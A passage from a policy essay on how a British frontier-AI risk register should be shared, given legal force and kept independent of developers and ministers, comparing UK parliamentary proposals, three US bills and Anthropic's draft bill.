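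The annex would contain the organisms and laboratory steps that models help with most, the requests that got past each company's safeguards, and intelligence about groups that have shown an interest. Few readers need any of this information, and nobody outside government needs all of it.

| Reader | What the reader needs | Where it belongs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A developer | The requests that defeated its own safeguards | Its own part of the annex |
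| A company that makes DNA to order | Which orders need closer checks | A separate part of the annex |
| A hospital | Which general preparations to make, such as stocks of protective equipment | The public text |
| An emergency planner | The scenario and its severity | Mostly the public text |
| A voter | That the risk exists, and what ministers are doing about it | The public text |

A fully public entry would be too vague for the DNA company, because the author couldn't safely tell it what to look for, and a fully secret entry would leave hospitals unprepared. Sharing the entry only with cleared companies would give developers what they needed, but it might also show employees of one company how to defeat a competitor's safeguards, which they have no reason to know.

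Restricted sharing is difficult to arrange in an emergency. In December 2011 an American advisory board asked two research teams to leave important details out of papers on how bird flu could become transmissible between mammals, so that only scientists who needed the details would receive them. Governments had no working system for this. A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication, partly because nobody could set up such a system quickly, and both papers appeared in full that year. A register's author should therefore agree who the recipients will be, and the rules for them, before there is anything urgent to send.

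### Could a secret register be authoritative?

A secret register can have legal force if the companies it binds can read it. The design basis threat, for example, binds nuclear operators, who can read its details even though the public can't. Companies can't obey requirements they haven't seen, so a register kept secret from them too could support only orders to particular companies, such as the Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic.

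Such a company could go to court, but it might not see all the evidence there either. British law allows closed hearings in some national security cases, where the judge considers secret material and a specially appointed lawyer argues for the excluded side. The lawyer generally can't discuss that material with the company. This would be a serious handicap in a dispute about an AI model, because the company's engineers might be the only people who could explain why a test was wrong.

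Experts would have much less reason to believe a secret register. Scientists with security clearances could vouch for it, and their colleagues might trust them, especially if earlier judgements had proved sound once declassified. But the disagreements about frontier AI are unusually deep. A researcher who thinks loss of control is implausible won't change her mind because a colleague who has always worried about it has seen a classified document. Commenting on the White House's framework, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said that "secret, voluntary rules" were no way to regulate such an important technology (Fortune, 2026).

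Ministers could use a secret register to set budgets, and intelligence agencies could use it to decide whom to watch. But much of the National Risk Register's influence depends on outsiders being able to read it. A charity that runs care homes can plan for a power cut lasting several days because the government has told it that one is plausible. If an AI-assisted attack became the most likely cause of such a power cut, the charity would need to know whether the power might stay off for longer, but not which model or flaw was involved.

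## What legal force and independence would the register need?

A developer may prefer to ignore a warning that would delay a profitable launch, whereas a care home has every reason to act on a warning about power cuts. Parliament could leave the register as advice, require developers to take account of it, or let a regulator use it to stop a release. Each option would need better evidence and a fairer procedure than the one before, because mistakes would cost companies more.

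### From advice to a power to stop

| Legal force | What a developer must do | Evidence needed | Procedure needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advice | Nothing | Enough to justify a warning, with its weaknesses stated | Expert review and quick correction of mistakes |
| Duty to take account | Assess the risk, and give reasons for departing from the entry | A documented link between a type of model and a harm | Consultation and published replies to objections |
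| Basis for stopping a release | Hold back or withdraw the model | Repeated tests of that model, and an estimate of the harm | Notice, a chance to reply, written reasons, a time limit and an appeal |

Advice can be influential even when it comes from a body with no powers, such as AISI. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, quoted a letter from AISI when he told MPs that humans must stay in control of AI. The letter warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

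Advice can also embarrass a company. In May 2024 a Commons committee wanted the government to name any developer that didn't submit its models for testing before release, as Wired-Gov reported. The government would have needed only a record of who had refused. Even a purely advisory register would need test results to call a particular model dangerous, because customers might stop buying that model.

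A duty to take account of a document, like the one platforms have with Ofcom's risk profiles, leaves room for disagreement. In 2005 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that a high-security hospital could review secluded psychiatric patients less often than an official code advised. The hospital needed cogent reasons to depart from the code, and the judges found that it had them. If Parliament applied the same test to developers, a company could depart from a register entry by showing that its model lacked the ability described, but not simply because it found the entry unconvincing.

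A developer could also challenge the entry itself. In a judicial review, British courts usually consider whether officials acted lawfully, fairly and rationally, not whether the court would have reached the same conclusion. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, lost such a case in August 2025 over the thresholds for the Online Safety Act's strictest duties. So a developer probably couldn't overturn a likelihood band of 5–25% by finding an expert who preferred 1–5%. It would have a better chance if the government body had ignored its test results or skipped a required consultation.

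Stopping a model requires much stronger evidence than listing a risk. Suppose that one new model in 50 is too dangerous to release, and that a test catches 90% of the dangerous ones but wrongly fails 5% of the others. Out of 1,000 models, the test would fail 18 dangerous ones and 49 safe ones, so only 27% of the failures would be dangerous. That is enough to justify an investigation, but weak grounds for a long ban. If a second team's equally accurate test also failed the model, and the two tests' errors were independent, the chance that the model was dangerous would rise to 87%. A regulator could order a two-week pause after the first failure and make a longer decision after the second. But the second test would add little if both teams used the same questions.

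### What Britain's parliamentary committees want

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants the government to fill all ten gaps it found. They include the lack of safety evidence before release, the lack of a power to halt deployment, and weak safeguards for irreversible releases. Open-weight models are the obvious example of the last. It would be reasonable to pause an open-weight release on weaker evidence than a pause would normally require, because a regulator can lift a mistaken two-week pause but can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

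The committee also suggests giving developers a statutory duty to prevent harm. A register would make such a duty much easier to enforce. A company whose model helped criminals black out a city might argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack, but that claim would be hard to believe if the register had described it a year earlier. An advisory register could therefore have legal consequences under another law, and its author should write every entry with that in mind.

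The committee also wants the government to protect the voluntary cooperation and talent that AISI's work depends on, which is another reason to give enforcement to a different body.

The committee believes that a government that answers to Parliament must decide what risk is acceptable. But responsibility inside government is divided. In an answer on weapons of mass destruction reproduced by Parallel Parliament, the technology department said that it didn't set thresholds for dangerous capabilities in areas that other departments are responsible for. It mentioned the Home Office, the Foreign Office, the Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Defence. If all four had to agree on a threshold for biological weapons, the register entry could be delayed for months. A law could name one minister to decide when they disagree.

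Parliament could instead define the dangers itself. ControlAI's *UK ASI Security Bill*, a campaign group's draft, lists four dangerous capabilities: cyberattack, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technology such as chemical weapons. This would settle some arguments before work on the register began. But the draft defines the cyberattack capability as the ability to break into systems "independently". A model that could only help a skilled gang would fall outside the definition, even if its help might let the gang black out a city. Parliament would do better to define the harms in law, such as deaths or the loss of essential services, and let the register identify which capabilities could cause them.

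The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) starts from different harms, such as sexualised deepfakes, software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities, and systems that flag workers for discipline without reasonable cause. The committee found that many regulators deal with some AI harms but none coordinates the work. It wants an AI Bill, a new regulator, strong sanctions and a ban on the most dangerous uses. Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, reports that the regulator would cover the entire AI supply chain.

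One regulator could enforce rules on both common harms and rare catastrophes, but thousands of complaints about the common harms might lead it to neglect the catastrophes. Parliament could prevent this by giving the frontier register its own staff and budget.

### What the British government has offered

Ministers have moved towards legislation but have not committed to an AI Bill. In September, the AI minister wrote to the business committee's chair that the government was considering the full range of interventions (Narayan, 2026). Two weeks later, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. A register could help the government agree on which risks to address, but it would not help much in deciding how far the rules should go.

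On 12 October, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). The government said it would look at how companies report serious AI incidents and near misses, and consider changes to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services.

The government then tabled a clause that went much further. Smith (2026) explains in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests, and punish those that refuse. If an energy company used a model, the model's developer could be covered by the bill as a critical supplier. In mid-November, the business committee still listed the lack of statutory access as a gap.

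Smith accepts that the risks are real but objects to such wide discretion, and to a late amendment that Parliament had perhaps one day to examine. She also cites research that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. More obstacles to release could leave British companies without the best tools for finding flaws in their own software.

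A register could narrow that discretion. The law could require ministers to cite a published entry whenever they ordered an inspection, or to write a provisional one within a week if the danger was new. A developer would then know what officials were looking for, and a court could check whether the order was related to the risk in the entry.

Burnham's November statement set out four principles: human control, transparency, independent verification, and developing AI for good. He suggested independent experts might work inside AI companies. He said organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of the increase may come from better detection, but a register's author could use those reports to estimate how often attackers attempt such attacks.

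### Three American bills and a company's draft

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the three main proposals for frontier AI in the US Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The table compares them with a draft that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers.

| Proposal | Who decides what is safe enough | Who tests | Who can stop a model |
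| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAFE AI Act | The government, through binding standards | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary |
| MONITOR Act | The new regulator, which must approve each advanced model | Independent verification organisations | The regulator, by refusing approval |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Nobody sets a binding federal standard | Independent verification organisations | The government |
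| Anthropic's draft | Congress, through a fixed list of three dangers | Private evaluators that certify themselves | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |

The SAFE AI Act would produce the best evidence for a register, because its evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release. CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep AI research under human oversight. A register entry on self-improving AI systems could then lead directly to a rule.

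The bill's sponsors promise due process, civil penalties and emergency powers for a "serious and immediate danger" (the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). The emergency power would start almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. At METR's doubling time, models' time horizons would grow 32-fold in that period. Until the other measures started, officials could stop a model but would have few of the routine test results they needed to decide when to do so.

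MONITOR puts the burden of proof on the developer, which can't release a model without approval. A register would work well with this system because applicants would know which risks to address. But an omission would matter more, because a company could get approval without considering an unlisted danger.

FRONTIER is the least prescriptive of the three bills. Without a binding standard, its verifiers could report that a model helps novices make a virus but have no official rule for how much help is too much. Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte's June draft of the bill would have overridden state AI laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). None of the three current bills would override stronger state laws.

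Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026)). With a fixed list, companies would know which dangers could get a model blocked, but Congress would have to pass another law to add one.

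The court provisions in Anthropic's draft bill drew the most criticism. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have to convince a federal judge to block a model, and the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. A register's score would then be one more opinion for the judge to weigh. The judge would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode complained that the draft doesn't mention the harm from failing to block the model.

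Suppose a two-week stop would cost a company and its customers $50 million, while releasing the model would carry a 10% chance of $1 billion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million, so the stop is worth ordering on money alone. A judge told to count only the cost of the stop could wrongly reject it, even with perfect evidence.

The Commerce Department's abrupt order in June gives Anthropic some reason to want a judge involved. A better rule would let officials stop a model immediately but require them to justify the order in court within a few days, where the judge would consider both kinds of harm. Anthropic said it would revise its draft bill after the criticism (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

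### Who should set the standards?

In September, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and more than a dozen other campaign groups asked the US Senate for compulsory independent audits and binding standards written by officials, not companies. They argued that companies had repeatedly broken the public's trust, and that neither voters nor lawmakers could tell whether developers followed their own safety commitments. These groups would find an advisory register useful as evidence but a poor substitute for rules.

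The White House has left controls and audits to companies through the accord of 29 September. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. A company can change its own controls in a day, while a government rule might take a year. But each company's board would still decide how much danger to accept on behalf of people who had no vote in the decision.

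On 30 November, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. This would bind OpenAI's competitors too, so no company would lose customers by being careful alone. But if the companies also chose the limits, they could set them just above the abilities of their next models. A public register could give outsiders an independent estimate of what a model at each limit might do.

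Others prefer private verification bodies. Celeste Maloy, the SAFE AI Act's Republican sponsor, wants outsiders to check companies' work, although her bill gives the testing to government. Private bodies can pay more than the civil service, and several of them could test different models at once. But a company could choose the most lenient one. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who warned that evaluators under Anthropic's draft would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft forbids payment that depends on the result, but an evaluator that fails a model could still lose the next contract.

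There is good evidence that a different payment system helps. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned pollution auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely than ordinary ones to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. AI evaluations need more judgement than pollution readings, so the improvement might be smaller. But a British regulator could easily copy the system by charging developers a fee and choosing their auditors itself.

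### Independence from developers

A legal right to test models would make AISI less dependent on developers' goodwill, but the register's staff might still hope to work for the companies they assess.

Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. In a letter in September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this a clear conflict of interest and asked whether there were any cases where recusal would not be enough.

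Recusal would rarely be enough for the head of a frontier AI register. Someone with a job or shares in Anthropic would have to step back from decisions affecting Anthropic and also from entries on its competitors, because a worse score for OpenAI could help Anthropic. There are only a handful of leading developers, so this would leave the head with very little to do. The head therefore shouldn't work for or own shares in any of them.

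The rules for researchers should be looser. Many of the people who can test these models have worked for a developer or expect to, and a five-year ban on joining one would deter good candidates. The author could stop staff from working on a former employer's models for two years, and require them to report job offers at once. A one-year wait before joining a developer might be enough to protect most confidential test results, since the time horizon METR measures for AI models grows tenfold in that time. Intelligence and details of a company's security would need protection for longer.

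The House of Lords' *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) warned that closed and open developers were each seeking rules that would favour their own business, and called for stronger governance and transparency at the AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then known. A register's reviewers should include people who know open-weight models well, or closed developers could persuade officials to exaggerate the danger from their cheaper competitors.

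### Independence from ministers

In February 2025, the then technology secretary told MPs that he was renaming the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute to reflect its focus on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse (Kyle, 2025). CAISI has changed its name twice. A new government is entitled to change priorities, but a register loses much of its value if old risks disappear from it for political reasons. The law could let ministers add a risk for the author to assess, but require a vote in Parliament to remove one.

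AISI also has a diplomatic role that could affect what it writes. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China while proceeding carefully as calls for regulation grow. A body with that role will find it awkward to publish a damaging entry just before a summit.

Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, which writes the official economic forecasts, is a useful model. A 2011 Act gives it complete discretion over how it does its work and a right to see the government information it needs. Its chair serves a five-year term, and the chancellor can't appoint or dismiss the chair without the consent of a Commons committee.

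These protections did not stop the government from announcing large tax cuts in September 2022 without publishing a forecast, although the office had offered one. In 2024 Parliament gave the office the power to assess such announcements on its own initiative. The body writing an AI register would need the same power from the start, because the assessment ministers least want to request could be the most important one.

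### Which safeguards would help most?

Fixed terms protect people from dismissal but don't protect the organisation. IRIS, the American chemical programme, lost its role because the EPA could reorganise it by memo. The body writing the register would need a legal mandate and a budget that covered several years. Otherwise, a minister who couldn't dismiss its head could still cut the number of testers.

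Published methods make political pressure easier to notice. If the rule is that a successful simulated attack raises the likelihood by one band, an author who leaves the score unchanged after one has to explain why. But ministers could still influence the choice of scenario, which often determines the score. The author should therefore publish ministers' and developers' comments on each draft, perhaps three months later, removing only genuine secrets.

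Outside review catches honest mistakes as well as distortions caused by pressure. It can also take decades, as it did with formaldehyde. For urgent entries, reviewers could have ten days to respond before publication and longer afterwards. Some reviewers would need security clearances, and none should have a financial interest in a developer.

Recording dissent takes little effort and would be especially valuable for loss of control, on which experts disagree deeply. The legal drawback is that a developer fighting an order would quote the dissenting reviewer in court. But hiding the disagreement would probably be worse, since British public bodies have a duty to be candid with the court in a judicial review. A judge would be more likely to trust an author who had explained in advance why the majority disagreed with the dissenter.

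Separating the body that writes the register from the one that enforces rules would do the most to keep companies sharing information. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but can't regulate airlines, and courts can't admit its accident reports as evidence in claims for damages. Pilots and manufacturers therefore have less to lose by helping it. The transportation secretary must reply to its recommendations within 90 days, so the government can't ignore them.

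For frontier AI, 90 days would be too long, and a regulator might need to reply to an urgent entry within two weeks. It would also need its own evidence if the law kept AISI's confidential findings out of court. If the entry specified a test, the regulator could order the developer to repeat it in front of an independent witness. If the model failed, the regulator could use the new result to stop the release without making AISI's researchers testify against a company whose next model they hoped to access.
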